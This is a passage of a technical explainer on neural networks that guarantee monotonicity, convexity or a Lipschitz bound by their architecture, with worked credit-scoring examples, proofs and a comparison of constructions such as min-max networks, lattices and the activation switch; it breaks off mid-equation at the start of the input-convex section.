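# Monotonic, convex and Lipschitz-bounded neural networks: guarantees by construction

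## What it means to build a property into a neural network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, which training sets so that the function fits a collection of examples. An ordinary network can end up as almost any function, but designers can restrict the architecture so that the function has a particular property at every setting of the parameters. In a monotonic network, the output never falls when a chosen input rises; in a convex network, the function curves upward like a bowl; and in a Lipschitz-bounded network, the output cannot change faster than a known rate. A property that holds in this way, whatever the training data, is called a guarantee by construction.

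Credit scoring shows why someone might want to build a property into a network. Suppose a bank trains a network on past loans, using 20 facts about each applicant, including the number of on-time payments. An applicant with 14 on-time payments scores 655. Two months later she has 16, nothing else about her has changed, and she scores 648. The figures are invented, but the fault occurs in practice, even in much simpler models. In *Adding common sense to machine learning with TensorFlow Lattice*, Narayan and Zhao describe a model that recommends coffee shops using distance as its only input. It behaved sensibly between 5 and 20 km, where it had plenty of training examples, but it rated shops 30 km away above shops 20 km away. They attribute this to noise where the data was sparse, and smoothing the curve did not fix it.

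### A network and three properties

A feedforward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. An affine layer multiplies a vector $x$ by a matrix $W$, whose entries are called weights, and adds a vector $b$, giving $Wx+b$. An activation function between affine layers acts on each number separately. The most common is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined by $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without activation functions, the whole network would be a single affine map. Training usually uses gradient descent, which computes how the error on the training examples would change with each weight, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times.

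A network small enough to check by hand can already have the bank's problem. Let $x$ be years of on-time payment and let the score be

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1).$$

Then $f(0)=0$, $f(1)=1$ and $f(2)=0$. The score rises for a year and then falls because of the weight $-2$. Gradient descent could well produce such a weight if the few applicants with long records happened to default.

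A function is *monotone* in an input $x_i$ if raising $x_i$, with everything else fixed, never lowers the output:

$$x_i\le x_i' \;\Rightarrow\; f(x_1,\dots,x_i,\dots,x_d)\le f(x_1,\dots,x_i',\dots,x_d).$$

The function $2x_1+x_2$ is monotone in both inputs. For example, moving from $(1,1)$ to $(2,1)$ raises it from 3 to 5. A function is *partially monotone* if the condition holds only for chosen inputs. For example, $x_1+x_2^2$ is monotone in $x_1$ but not in $x_2$, because raising $x_2$ from $-1$ to 0 lowers the output by 1. If the bank wants a score that never rises with an input, such as missed payments, it can flip that input's sign and use the same definition. The inequality is also weak, so a monotone credit score cannot fall when an applicant's record improves, but it may stay the same.

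A function is *convex* if its graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points. For every $x$, $y$ and every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

$$f(\lambda x+(1-\lambda)y)\le \lambda f(x)+(1-\lambda)f(y).$$

For the convex function $f(x)=x^2$, the value at the midpoint of 0 and 2 is 1, which is less than 2, the average of the values at the two endpoints. Convexity is useful in optimization because a search that only goes downhill cannot get stuck at a point that is the best in its neighbourhood but not the best overall. This matters when a network stands in for an objective function that another program has to minimize.

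A function is *Lipschitz* with constant $L$ if

$$\|f(x)-f(y)\|\le L\,\|x-y\|$$

for all $x$ and $y$, where the bars denote a stated measure of length, usually the Euclidean one. With $f(x)=3x$, an input change of 0.1 produces an output change of 0.3, and $L=3$. By contrast, $x^2$ has no finite constant on the whole line, since it gets steeper without limit. Being Lipschitz is nothing special for a network. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that every feedforward network made of standard layers, attention layers aside, has some finite constant. The trouble is that after ordinary training nobody knows its value. In a Lipschitz-bounded network the designer fixes a ceiling on $L$ beforehand.

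The toy score $f$ above fails the test for monotonicity. It also fails the test for convexity, because its value at 1 exceeds the average of its values at 0 and 2. It passes the Lipschitz test with $L=1$, because its slopes are all 0, 1 or $-1$. A function that gives every applicant a score of 500 passes all three tests, so a model can have all three properties and still be inaccurate.

### Three routes to a property

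The bank can try to get its monotone score during training, after training or before it.

During training it can use a *soft constraint*, a penalty for violations. At each training example the software computes the slope of the score with respect to on-time payments and adds to the training loss whenever that slope is negative:

$$\text{loss}=\text{error}+\mu\sum_n \max\!\left(0,\,-\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}\big(x^{(n)}\big)\right).$$

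Here $x^{(n)}$ is the $n$-th example, $x_1$ is the number of on-time payments, and $\mu$ sets how heavily violations count. The penalty takes little compute and leaves the network able to represent any function it could before. But Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) point out in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* that such penalties usually apply at the dataset's own samples, so they enforce monotonicity only on inputs that resemble the training data. Even on those inputs, training balances the penalty against the error term, so some violations may remain. Where data are sparse, as they were where the coffee-shop model went wrong, the penalty has few points to act on.

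Testing the finished model more thoroughly doesn't close this gap. With 20 inputs and ten values for each, there are $10^{20}$ combinations. Brau and colleagues point out, in discussing robustness to small input changes, that tests on known cases show only how the model behaves on those cases.

After training, the bank can use *post-hoc verification*, in which a separate algorithm tries to prove that the finished network has the property for all inputs in some region, including untested ones. If the property fails, a complete verifier produces a counterexample, here a pair of applicants whose scores are in the wrong order. An incomplete verifier may only return "unknown". Complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so it can become impractical as the network grows. A proof also applies only to the weights that were verified, so the bank has to run the verifier again when it retrains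 on next year's loans. A counterexample shows that the network is faulty but doesn't repair it. Some researchers combine the two approaches by training with a penalty and then using a solver to certify the result.

*Construction* builds the property into the architecture before training. The property then holds for the random initial weights, at every step of gradient descent, after every retraining, and on inputs far outside the data. Narayan and Zhao give the example of a model that scores law-school applicants. Before training it, its makers can promise users that "The learned function never penalizes higher GPA and higher LSAT scores." Neither a penalty nor a verifier can support a promise that early. The drawback is that the restriction reduces the set of functions the network can represent, and may exclude the best one for the data.

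Lipschitz-bounded networks fit less neatly into the "before" category, and Brau and colleagues list them as acting at both training and test time. The construction fixes the constant $L$ for the whole function, but whether a small change to an input could flip its classification also depends on the margin between the winning class's score and the runner-up's. That margin differs for every input, so it has to be computed at test time, which takes a single pass through the network and no external solver. The result proves only that the classification is stable, so a classifier that is confidently wrong about an image will remain wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood.

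### Why the properties survive stacking

A deep network is a composition of layers, each applied to the output of the one before, and nobody can check the whole network for every possible setting of a million weights. In all three families, the designer instead chooses a property that composition preserves and uses only layers that have it. The property can then be proved one layer at a time, for a network of any depth.

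A composition of monotone functions is monotone. If $h$ and $g$ are monotone and $x\le x'$, then $h(x)\le h(x')$, and therefore $g(h(x))\le g(h(x'))$. For vectors, $x\le x'$ means that each coordinate of $x'$ is at least as large as the same coordinate of $x$. An affine layer $Wx+b$ is monotone in this sense exactly when all entries of $W$ are non-negative. ReLU is also monotone, so a ReLU network with only non-negative weights is monotone.

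Narayan and Zhao note that this condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the $-2$ in the toy score becomes $-0.5$, the slopes are 0, 1 and 0.5 and the score never falls, even though one weight is still negative. A sign rule still rejects this network. Every construction of this kind is conservative to some degree, because it admits only networks whose desired property can be checked one layer at a time.

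Lipschitz bounds compose by multiplication. If $g$ has constant $L_g$ and $h$ has constant $L_h$, then

$$\|g(h(x))-g(h(y))\|\le L_g\|h(x)-h(y)\|\le L_gL_h\|x-y\|.$$

Ten layers with constant 2 give a bound of 1,024, while ten with constant 1 give a bound of 1, so most designs keep every layer at 1. The product can be much larger than the network's true constant. In the toy score, the first layer sends $x$ to the pair $(x,\,x-1)$, which stretches distances by $\sqrt2$, and the output weights, 1 and $-2$, can stretch them by $\sqrt5$. The bound is therefore $\sqrt{10}$, about 3.2, but the true constant is 1. Multiplying the layer constants of an ordinary trained network typically gives a similar overestimate, and a much worse one when the network is deep.

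With convexity there is a catch. Both $h(x)=x^2$ and $g(z)=(z-1)^2$ are convex. Their composition, $(x^2-1)^2$, equals 0 at $x=-1$, 1 at $x=0$ and 0 again at $x=1$, so it has a hump in the middle. The proof shows what went wrong. Since $h$ is convex,

$$h(\lambda x+(1-\lambda)y)\le\lambda h(x)+(1-\lambda)h(y).$$

The next step applies $g$ to both sides, and the inequality keeps its direction only if $g$ is non-decreasing. Given that, the convexity of $g$ finishes the job:

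$$g\big(h(\lambda x+(1-\lambda)y)\big)\le g\big(\lambda h(x)+(1-\lambda)h(y)\big)\le\lambda g(h(x))+(1-\lambda)g(h(y)).$$

In the example, $g$ decreases between 0 and 1, so the argument fails there. The general rule for stacking convex functions therefore also requires the outer one to be non-decreasing. But if $h$ is affine, its inequality is an equality, so $g$ can be any convex function. This means a convex network can apply weights of either sign directly to its input, and has to restrict the sign only of weights that act on the output of an earlier activation.

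Composition also preserves properties that the designer did not ask for. ReLU and affine layers with non-negative weights are both monotone and convex, and Sartor and colleagues observe that compositions of monotone convex functions are too. If a bank builds a monotone credit score from these two parts alone, the score is therefore also convex, so each further on-time payment counts for at least as much as the one before. The bank probably believes that each further payment should count for less.

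Other plausible requirements are harder to maintain across several layers. An example is the requirement that a coffee shop's average rating count for more when it is based on many reviews. Narayan and Zhao can impose this on a single layer, but they advise caution with such multi-input constraints inside deep models, because it is hard to work out what they imply for the model as a whole.

### The precedent in critical software

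Engineers of safety-critical software made a similar trade decades ago, giving up part of a programming language so that tools could analyse the rest. The most widely used subset of C is MISRA C, which began in the motor industry. *The MISRA C Coding Standard and its Role in the Development* (Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill, 2018) traces it to a 1994 guideline that recommended a restricted language partly to "facilitate static analysis", the examination of a program without running it. MISRA C's Rule 17.2 forbids recursion, in which a function calls itself directly or through other functions. Each pending call occupies memory on the program's stack, and a recursive function may call itself any number of times. *A Rationale-Based Classification of MISRA C Guidelines* (Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill, 2021) explains the ban by the difficulty of bounding the stack such code needs, since an overflow can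 be catastrophic. *The Power of 10*, a short set of rules for critical C code, also bans recursion. It explains that without recursion the graph of which function calls which has no cycles, and analysers can use this to prove limits on stack use. SPARK, a subset of the language Ada, restricts aliasing, where two names refer to the same piece of memory. According to AdaCore's *Language Restrictions*, part of the SPARK user's guide, aliasing makes proofs less precise and requires more manual work.

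The parallel with neural networks is limited. The SPARK reference manual from AdaCore lists several kinds of analysis that the subset supports, from checks for uninitialized variables to proofs of whatever contracts the programmer has written. A language subset thus supports an open-ended list of specifications, but somebody still has to carry out the analysis for each one. A monotone architecture guarantees one theorem without further analysis and leaves most other questions open. For example, the bank's score can be monotone in on-time payments and still treat two districts differently.

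Language subsets also leave room for exceptions. MISRA classes Rule 17.2 as "required", which means a project may break it if it records a written justification, so a program with one justified recursive function can still comply. The theorem about monotone networks, by contrast, no longer applies if even one weight that should be non-negative drops below zero, and the bank then has to verify its network like any other.

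## How monotone networks are built and why they are monotone

The simplest monotone networks have only non-negative weights, but gradient descent can make weights negative. The usual remedy is to train an unrestricted parameter $z$ and use $w=|z|$, $w=z^2$ or $w=e^z$ as the weight, which keeps $w$ non-negative for every $z$. *Deep Lattice Networks and Partial Monotonic Functions* (You, Ding and colleagues, 2017) instead clips the weights, resetting any negative ones to zero after each gradient step. The reset must also run after the last step to guarantee monotonicity.

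You et al. trace the use of non-negative weights to a 1993 paper by Archer and Wang. Researchers have since found several other constructions, most of which aim to let monotone networks represent a wider range of functions or to make them easier to train.

### A sign for each input

A bank rarely wants a score that rises with every input. Runje and Shankaranarayana (2022), in *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, give each input $i$ an indicator $t_i$, which is 1 if the output should rise with the input, $-1$ if it should fall and 0 if the input is free. In the first layer, the program replaces the weight $w_{ji}$ from input $i$ to unit $j$ with

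$$w'_{ji}=\begin{cases}|w_{ji}| & \text{if } t_i=1\\ -|w_{ji}| & \text{if } t_i=-1\\ w_{ji} & \text{if } t_i=0.\end{cases}$$

With indicators $(1,-1,0)$, the weights $(-2,3,-4)$ become $(2,-3,-4)$. *Data-driven particle dynamics* (2025) uses this method with indicators $(1,-1)$ to learn an internal energy that rises with entropy and falls with volume.

From the second layer on, all weights must be non-negative, because any hidden unit may depend on a monotone input. The output can still be non-monotone in a free input $u$. For example, the network can compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-u)=|u|$ with a negative weight only in the first layer. Runje and Shankaranarayana also describe a variant in which an ordinary network first processes the free inputs and passes its results to the monotone layers.

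### The ReLU trap

A ReLU network with non-negative weights can only be convex, and making it larger doesn't help. Suppose the right score $h$ rises by one point over the first year of on-time payment and then stays level, so that $h(0)=0$, $h(1)=1$ and $h(2)=1$. If a convex function $g$ stays within $\varepsilon$ of $h$ at these three points, then

$$1-\varepsilon\;\le\; g(1)\;\le\;\frac{g(0)+g(2)}{2}\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon+(1+\varepsilon)}{2}=\frac12+\varepsilon,$$

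and therefore $\varepsilon\ge\frac14$. However many units the network has, it misses by at least a quarter of a point somewhere.

Runje and Shankaranarayana show the same thing by fitting $x^3$ between $-1$ and $1$, where the curve is concave below zero and convex above. Increasing the number of ReLU units with non-negative weights from 2 to 32 did not significantly improve the fit, since the network could not fit the concave half. An unconstrained ReLU network can fit both halves but is not guaranteed to be monotone.

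Early monotone networks avoided this problem by using activations such as the sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which is convex on the left and concave on the right. But a sigmoid is almost flat far out on either side, so it passes almost no gradient back there. Non-negative weights make this more likely because the terms in each sum add up, whereas positive and negative terms largely cancel in an ordinary network. Twenty inputs near 1 with weights near 0.5 sum to 10, where the slope of the sigmoid is about 0.00005. A well-chosen bias can offset the sum, and You and colleagues start the biases of their linear layers at minus the expected sum for a similar reason. Sartor and colleagues also object that a network built from bounded activations is itself bounded, so it cannot continue a rising trend beyond the training data.

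### Repairs that keep ReLU

Runje and Shankaranarayana's repair uses the *point reflection* of an activation $\sigma$, defined as $\sigma'(z)=-\sigma(-z)$. For ReLU this is $\min(z,0)$, which is monotone like ReLU but concave. They split each layer's units into three groups. One group uses ReLU, another uses its reflection, and the third uses a bounded function built from the two, which clips $z$ to the interval from $-1$ to 1. All three functions are non-decreasing, so the proof of monotonicity doesn't change, and the layer has no more parameters than an ordinary one.

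Runje and Shankaranarayana consider the bounded units crucial. In their account, convex and concave units are enough for the cubic but not for a sigmoid. Sartor and colleagues argue that the bounded units are unnecessary. The sigmoid example does hold for a single hidden layer. There, a ReLU unit contributes a slope that starts at zero and later becomes positive, while a reflected unit contributes a slope that starts positive and later becomes zero. An S-shaped curve is flat on the far left, which rules out reflected units, and ReLU units alone cannot level off on the right. With a second layer the difficulty disappears. The function

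$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\min(x-\tfrac12,\,0)+1\big)$$

is 0 up to $x=-\frac12$, climbs to 1 at $x=\frac12$ and stays there. Sartor and colleagues prove that four layers are enough to approximate any monotone function if the activations alternate between levelling off on the left and levelling off on the right.

They also find that a designer can get the alternation without using two activations, by making all weights non-positive. A layer with non-positive weights reverses the order of its inputs, and a second such layer reverses it back. If $A$ and $B$ are matrices with non-negative entries, then

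$$-A\,\sigma(-Bx+b)=A\,\sigma'(Bx-b),$$

so two layers with non-positive weights and activation $\sigma$ between them compute the same function as two layers with non-negative weights and the reflected activation. For example, $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ has the weights $-1$ and $-1$ and equals $\min(x,1)$. That is the score that levels off after a year, which a ReLU network with non-negative weights cannot reproduce.

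Such a network may never start to learn. If the biases start at zero and all inputs are positive, every sum in the first layer is negative, every ReLU returns zero, and no gradient reaches the weights. If all inputs are negative, the ReLUs in the second layer return zero instead. The designer therefore has to choose the initial biases carefully.

Sartor and colleagues' final design, the *activation switch*, removes the constraint on the weights. Each layer splits its weight matrix $W$ into a positive part and a negative part, entry by entry, and computes its output $y$ from its input $x$ as follows:

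$$W^+=\max(W,0),\qquad W^-=\min(W,0),$$
$$y=W^+\sigma(x)+W^-\sigma(-x)+b.$$

The term $W^+\sigma(x)$ is non-decreasing in $x$ because $\sigma$ is non-decreasing and the weights in $W^+$ are non-negative. The term $W^-\sigma(-x)$ is also non-decreasing, because $\sigma(-x)$ is non-increasing and the weights in $W^-$ are non-positive. The layer is therefore monotone for every matrix $W$.

A ReLU unit with weights $(2,-3)$, no bias and input $(1,-1)$ has $\sigma(x)=(1,0)$ and $\sigma(-x)=(0,1)$, so its output is $2\cdot1-3\cdot1=-1$. Raising the second input from $-1$ to 0 makes $\sigma(-x)$ zero and increases the output to 2, even though the weight on that input is negative. In this design the output never falls when an input rises, whatever the signs of the weights. A positive weight $w$ contributes $w\max(x,0)$, which is convex, and a negative one contributes $|w|\min(x,0)$, which is concave.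 Gradient descent can change a weight's contribution from one shape to the other during training. Sartor and colleagues used PyTorch's standard initialization without tuning it. The simplest implementation needs a second matrix multiplication per layer, but they noticed no slowdown in the networks they tested.

### Minima of maxima

Sill (1997), in *Monotonic Networks*, used minima and maxima in place of activation functions. His network has $K$ groups of linear units. It takes the largest value in each group and then the smallest of the group results:

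$$f(x)=\min_{1\le k\le K}\;\max_{1\le j\le h_k}\big(w^{(k,j)}\cdot x-b^{(k,j)}\big),$$

where $h_k$ is the number of units in group $k$ and all weights are non-negative. If $x$ rises, no linear unit falls. The largest of several numbers cannot fall when none of them falls, and neither can the smallest, so $f$ is monotone.

The maximum of linear functions is convex, but a minimum of convex functions need not be, and that is how the design escapes the trap. A group with the units 0 and $x$, together with a group containing only the constant 1, gives $\min(\max(0,x),1)$, the ramp from the sigmoid example. With a single group the network is convex, and with one unit in each group it is concave. (Igel (2023), in *Smooth Min-Max Monotonic Networks*, has these two cases the other way round, apparently by a slip.)

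The drawback is that, for any one input, only the one linear unit that determines the output receives a gradient during training. A unit that never determines the output on any training example gets no gradient and will probably stay useless. Igel calls such units silent. In his experiments, only a small fraction of the units were active on test data after training, so the network fitted the data with far fewer linear pieces than it had units.

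Igel replaces the maximum with a smooth function, the scaled log-sum-exp:

$$\mathrm{LSE}_\beta(a_1,\dots,a_n)=\frac1\beta\log\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\beta a_i}.$$

For $\beta>0$, the smooth maximum exceeds the true maximum by at most $\ln(n)/\beta$. Replacing $\beta$ with $-\beta$ gives a smooth minimum with the same error bound. For the values 1 and 2 with $\beta=1$, the smooth maximum is about 2.31 instead of 2. Its derivative is 0.73 instead of 1 with respect to the larger value and 0.27 instead of zero with respect to the smaller, so training can still improve the unit with the smaller value.

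*Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (2026) derives the slope of the smooth network, which is a positive factor times a weighted average of the slopes of all its linear units. The averaging weights are all positive and no unit has a negative slope, so the network is still monotone.

Igel lets training adjust $\beta$ as well. With his settings of six groups of six units and an initial $\beta=e^{-1}\approx0.37$, the initial network can differ from the hard version by up to $\ln(6)/0.37\approx4.9$. The network starts very smooth, and training can sharpen it if fitting the data requires corners.

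Inverting the network means finding the input at which its output reaches a given level, and smoothing makes this harder. In the hard version, a single division gives the input at which each linear unit reaches the level. A group reaches it at the smallest of its units' inputs, and the network reaches it at the largest of its groups' inputs. *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives this formula for the hard network and explains that the smooth network has no such closed form.

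*Monotone Optimisation with Learned Projections* (2026) smooths the same structure with power means. These are averages with an adjustable exponent $p$, and they approach the hard maximum and minimum as $p$ grows. Power means need positive inputs, so each linear unit's output must first pass through a function that makes it positive.

Researchers still use min-max networks, although Runje and Shankaranarayana described them as very difficult to train and not used in practice. For example, *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) extends the idea by taking maxima of linear units with non-negative weights, passing each maximum through another monotone network, and taking the minimum of the results.

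A min-max network grows slowly with the number of inputs. Each linear unit needs one weight per input and a bias, so Igel's network of 36 units with 20 inputs has 757 parameters, including $\beta$. For partial monotonicity, only the weights on the monotone inputs have to be non-negative. Igel also allows a separate network to set the slope for a monotone input, as long as it takes only the unconstrained inputs and its outputs are non-negative. In a credit model, each additional on-time payment could then raise the score more for one type of loan than for another, but could never lower it.

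### Lattices

A lattice starts from a table of values. Suppose the bank rescales on-time payments $x_1$ and income $x_2$ to lie between 0 and 1 and stores one score for each corner of the unit square. With $\theta_{10}$ as the score at $x_1=1$, $x_2=0$, and so on, the model interpolates between the corners:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=(1-x_1)(1-x_2)\theta_{00}+(1-x_1)x_2\,\theta_{01}+x_1(1-x_2)\theta_{10}+x_1x_2\,\theta_{11}.$$

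The four factors are non-negative and add up to 1, so the output is a weighted average of the corner scores. Take $\theta_{00}=0.1$, $\theta_{01}=0.3$, $\theta_{10}=0.5$ and $\theta_{11}=0.9$. At the centre of the square each factor is $\frac14$, and the output is $1.8/4=0.45$. For $D$ inputs, the formula that You and colleagues use is

$$f(x)=\sum_{v\in\{0,1\}^D}\theta_v\prod_{d=1}^{D}x_d^{\,v_d}(1-x_d)^{1-v_d},$$

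where $v$ runs over the corners of the $D$-dimensional cube.

To find out when the lattice is monotone in $x_1$, differentiate the two-input formula:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}=(1-x_2)(\theta_{10}-\theta_{00})+x_2(\theta_{11}-\theta_{01}).$$

The slope is a weighted average of two differences, each between neighbouring corners, meaning corners that differ only in $x_1$. If both differences are non-negative, the slope is too. In the example they are 0.4 and 0.6, so the slope always lies between those two numbers. Conversely, at $x_2=0$ the slope equals the first difference, and at $x_2=1$ it equals the second, so a negative difference would make the function fall along that edge. The lattice is therefore monotone in $x_1$ exactly when

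$$\theta_{00}\le\theta_{10}\quad\text{and}\quad\theta_{01}\le\theta_{11}.$$

The same reasoning works for more inputs, because the slope in each direction is a weighted average of the differences along all edges of the cube that run in that direction. To make the function monotone in only some inputs, a designer imposes the inequalities only for those directions.

These inequalities exclude no monotone lattice, so they are not conservative in the way that sign rules for weights are.

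During training, a gradient step can push the corner values out of order, so You and colleagues' program moves them to the nearest table that satisfies the inequalities, a correction called a projection. Suppose a step lowers $\theta_{11}$ in the example from 0.9 to 0.2, which is below both $\theta_{01}=0.3$ and $\theta_{10}=0.5$. The nearest valid table replaces the 0.5 and the 0.2 with their average, 0.35. This is still above 0.3, so the other two values can stay the same. For large tables, You and colleagues compute the projection with an iterative method that stops once it has converged to within $10^{-7}$. The guarantee therefore depends on the projection, whereas with the activation switch no parameter values can break monotonicity. Igel mentions a later design, hierarchical lattice layers, that uses unconstrained gradient descent.

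A major weakness of lattices is their size. A lattice with $D$ inputs has $2^D$ corner values, and monotonicity in all inputs takes $D\cdot2^{D-1}$ inequalities. Ten inputs need 1,024 values and 5,120 inequalities, while the bank's 20 inputs would need 1,048,576 values and about 10.5 million inequalities. According to You and colleagues, this growth restricted single lattices to around 16 inputs. Lattices with more than two grid points per input grow even faster.

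### Calibrators and deep lattice networks

With only two grid points per input, a lattice is a straight line along each axis. A calibrator supplies the bends. It is a one-dimensional piecewise-linear function with fixed input positions, called keypoints, and a trainable output at each. It is non-decreasing exactly when these outputs are in order:

$$b_1\le b_2\le\dots\le b_K.$$

Suppose a calibrator for on-time payments has keypoints at 0, 12 and 24 with outputs 0, 0.7 and 1. It maps 14 payments to $0.7+0.3\cdot\frac{2}{12}=0.75$ and 16 payments to 0.80. If the calibrator feeds a monotone lattice, two more on-time payments cannot lower an applicant's score.

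This calibrator is concave, since the first 12 payments count for more than the next 12. Seungil You and colleagues point out that every calibrator is also a weighted sum of shifted ReLUs. In that form, the change of slope at 12 payments requires a ReLU with a weight of about $-0.033$, which a non-negativity constraint on the weights would forbid. If the program instead stores the calibrator's outputs at the keypoints, it can enforce monotonicity by keeping those outputs in non-decreasing order.

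An *ensemble* of small lattices, each taking only a few inputs, avoids the exponential growth. Ten lattices with five inputs each have 320 corner values in total. The designer then has to decide which inputs to group together, because two inputs can interact inside a lattice only if that lattice takes both. Random assignment works but needs large ensembles. An earlier heuristic trained a small lattice for every pair of inputs to find the strongest interactions. For You and colleagues, this took a large share of the training time once there were more than 50 inputs.

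Their deep lattice networks avoid the choice by putting a linear layer before the ensemble, so that each lattice input is a trainable combination of the original inputs. A typical network consists of calibrators, a linear layer, more calibrators, an ensemble of lattices, a third layer of calibrators and a final linear layer. One of their classifiers has 49 inputs and 30 lattices of five inputs each. Only 960 of its 27,903 parameters are in the lattices, and the rest are in the calibrators and linear layers.

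Besides rescaling, the intermediate calibrators make it useful to stack lattices. You et al. prove that if lattices feed directly into another lattice and each reads a separate set of inputs, one larger lattice could represent the result. Stacking lattices therefore adds flexibility only if other layers come between them.

To make the whole network monotone in on-time payments, the program has to track which later values depend on that input. The linear layer has one matrix with non-negative weights for the monotone inputs and an unrestricted matrix for the free ones. If at least one input of a lattice is monotone, the lattice's output counts as a monotone input to the next layer. Every path from on-time payments to the score then passes only through non-decreasing functions, while paths that carry only free inputs remain unrestricted.

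### Integrating a positive derivative

Wehenkel and Louppe (2019), in *Unconstrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, start from the fact that a function with a positive derivative always increases. They train an ordinary network $g$ whose output is always positive, for example because its last step is an exponential, and integrate it:

$$f(x)=c+\int_0^x g(t)\,dt.$$

For $x<x'$, the difference $f(x')-f(x)$ is the integral of $g$ from $x$ to $x'$, which is positive, so $f$ is strictly increasing and therefore invertible. The weights inside $g$ can have any sign, and the activations can have any shape. Wehenkel and Louppe needed invertibility because they used $f$ in normalizing flows, which represent a complicated probability distribution by transforming a simple one through invertible functions.

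A computer usually has to approximate the integral from the values of $g$ at several points, so each prediction takes many passes through the network. The proof applies to the exact integral, and a crude approximation can decrease as $x$ increases. Suppose $g$ drops sharply from 1 to 0.1 at $t=1$, and the program uses only the midpoint, estimating the integral as $x\cdot g(x/2)$. The estimate is 1.9 at $x=1.9$ but 0.21 at $x=2.1$, although the true integral rises from 1.09 to 1.11. Using more points makes such errors smaller.

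Free inputs are easy to include, because $g$ and $c$ can depend on them in any way. Including several monotone inputs is harder. If $g(t,x_2)$ is positive, the integral over $t$ increases with its upper limit $x_1$, but it can still fall when $x_2$ rises. The designer can sum one integral per monotone input, with each integral depending only on that input and the free ones. The sum is monotone, but the monotone inputs can't interact in it.

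### Adding a linear term to a network with bounded slope

A Lipschitz bound can also produce monotonicity. If the bound is $\lambda$, the network's slope never falls below $-\lambda$, so adding $\lambda x$ to the output makes the slope non-negative everywhere. The toy score $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, which rose for a year and then fell, has slopes 0, 1 and $-1$. Adding $x$ changes these to 1, 2 and 0. The new score is 0, 2 and 2 at 0, 1 and 2 years, and it never falls, even though it still contains the weight $-2$.

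Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, apply this to any chosen set $S$ of inputs. They developed the architecture for classifying particle decays at CERN. Starting from a network $g$ with a bounded Lipschitz constant, they define

$$f(x)=g(x)+\lambda\sum_{i\in S}x_i.$$

The bound on $g$ uses the 1-norm, which measures the distance between two inputs by adding up the absolute differences of their coordinates:

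$$|g(x)-g(y)|\le\lambda\sum_i|x_i-y_i|.$$

If one input in $S$ rises by $\delta>0$ and the others stay fixed, the input vector moves a distance of $\delta$, so $g$ falls by at most $\lambda\delta$. The linear term rises by exactly $\lambda\delta$, so $f$ cannot fall. To make $f$ monotone in only some inputs, the designer leaves the others out of the sum.

Nolte and colleagues write that the construction does not work with other norms. Strictly speaking, the sum is still monotone with the Euclidean norm, because a change in a single coordinate has length $\delta$ in that norm too. What suffers is the range of functions. A bound in the 1-norm limits each partial derivative of $g$ to the range from $-\lambda$ to $\lambda$ separately, so each slope of $f$ in $S$ can take any value from 0 to $2\lambda$, whatever the others are. A Euclidean bound limits the length of the whole gradient:

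$$\sqrt{\sum_i\left(\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}\right)^2}\le\lambda.$$

For $f$ to be flat in two inputs at once, both derivatives of $g$ would have to be $-\lambda$. The gradient of $g$ would then have length $\sqrt2\,\lambda$, which exceeds the bound of $\lambda$. If the two slopes of $f$ are equal, each must be at least $(1-1/\sqrt2)\lambda\approx0.29\lambda$. This minimum rises with every added monotone input, reaching about $0.78\lambda$ for 20 inputs with equal slopes. A credit score built this way could therefore never level off in all its monotone inputs at once.

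Even with the 1-norm, the designer has to choose $\lambda$, and $f$ can never be steeper than $2\lambda$ in a monotone input. For $f$ to be flat in such an input, $g$ must have a slope of exactly $-\lambda$. Networks with bounded weights and ReLU activations have trouble reaching this slope, so Nolte and colleagues use an activation that sorts groups of values instead of clipping them. An advantage of the bound is that it limits how fast the output can change in every input, including those not required to be monotone.

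The table compares the constructions. An "ordinary" size means that each additional input adds one weight per unit in the first layer.

| Construction | Constraint | Training | Growth with the number of inputs | Partial monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights with mixed activations | Sign of each weight | Gradient descent on unrestricted parameters that determine the weights | Ordinary | Free signs for free inputs in the first layer only |
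| Activation switch | None on the weights; their sign selects the activation | Plain gradient descent | Ordinary, with a second matrix product per layer in the simplest version | An ordinary first layer for the free inputs |
| Min-max network, hard or smooth | Non-negative weights in the linear units | Gradient descent; silent units in the hard version | One weight per input in each linear unit | Free signs for free inputs |
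| Single lattice | Order of neighbouring corner values | Gradient step, then projection | $2^D$ corner values | Inequalities only along the monotone directions |
| Deep lattice network | Ordered calibrator outputs and corner values, non-negative linear weights | Gradient step, then projection of each layer | $2^S$ values per lattice with $S$ inputs, plus calibrators and linear layers | Separate linear weights for free inputs; monotone status carries over from layer to layer |
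| Integral of a positive network | Positive output of the inner network | Gradient descent through a numerical integral | One integral per monotone input | Free inputs enter the inner network directly |
| Bounded network plus linear term | Lipschitz constant at most $\lambda$ in the 1-norm | Gradient descent with rescaled weights | Ordinary | No linear term for free inputs |

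## How input-convex networks are built and why they are convex

A ReLU network with only non-negative weights is convex as well as monotone. Because it is monotone, it can't represent some of the costs that a program has to minimize. The cost of heating a building, for example, falls and then rises as the power goes up, because too little power leaves the tenants cold and too much wastes fuel. In *Input Convex Neural Networks*, Amos, Xu and Kolter (2016) keep the convexity and drop the monotonicity. They require only the weights that act on hidden units to be non-negative, and they connect the input directly to every layer through weights of either sign.

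### The recursion and the proof

For an input $x$, the network computes

$$z_1=g_0(V_0x+b_0),\qquad z_{i+1}=g_i(W_iz_i+V_ix+b_i)\quad\text{for } i=1,\dots,k-1,$$

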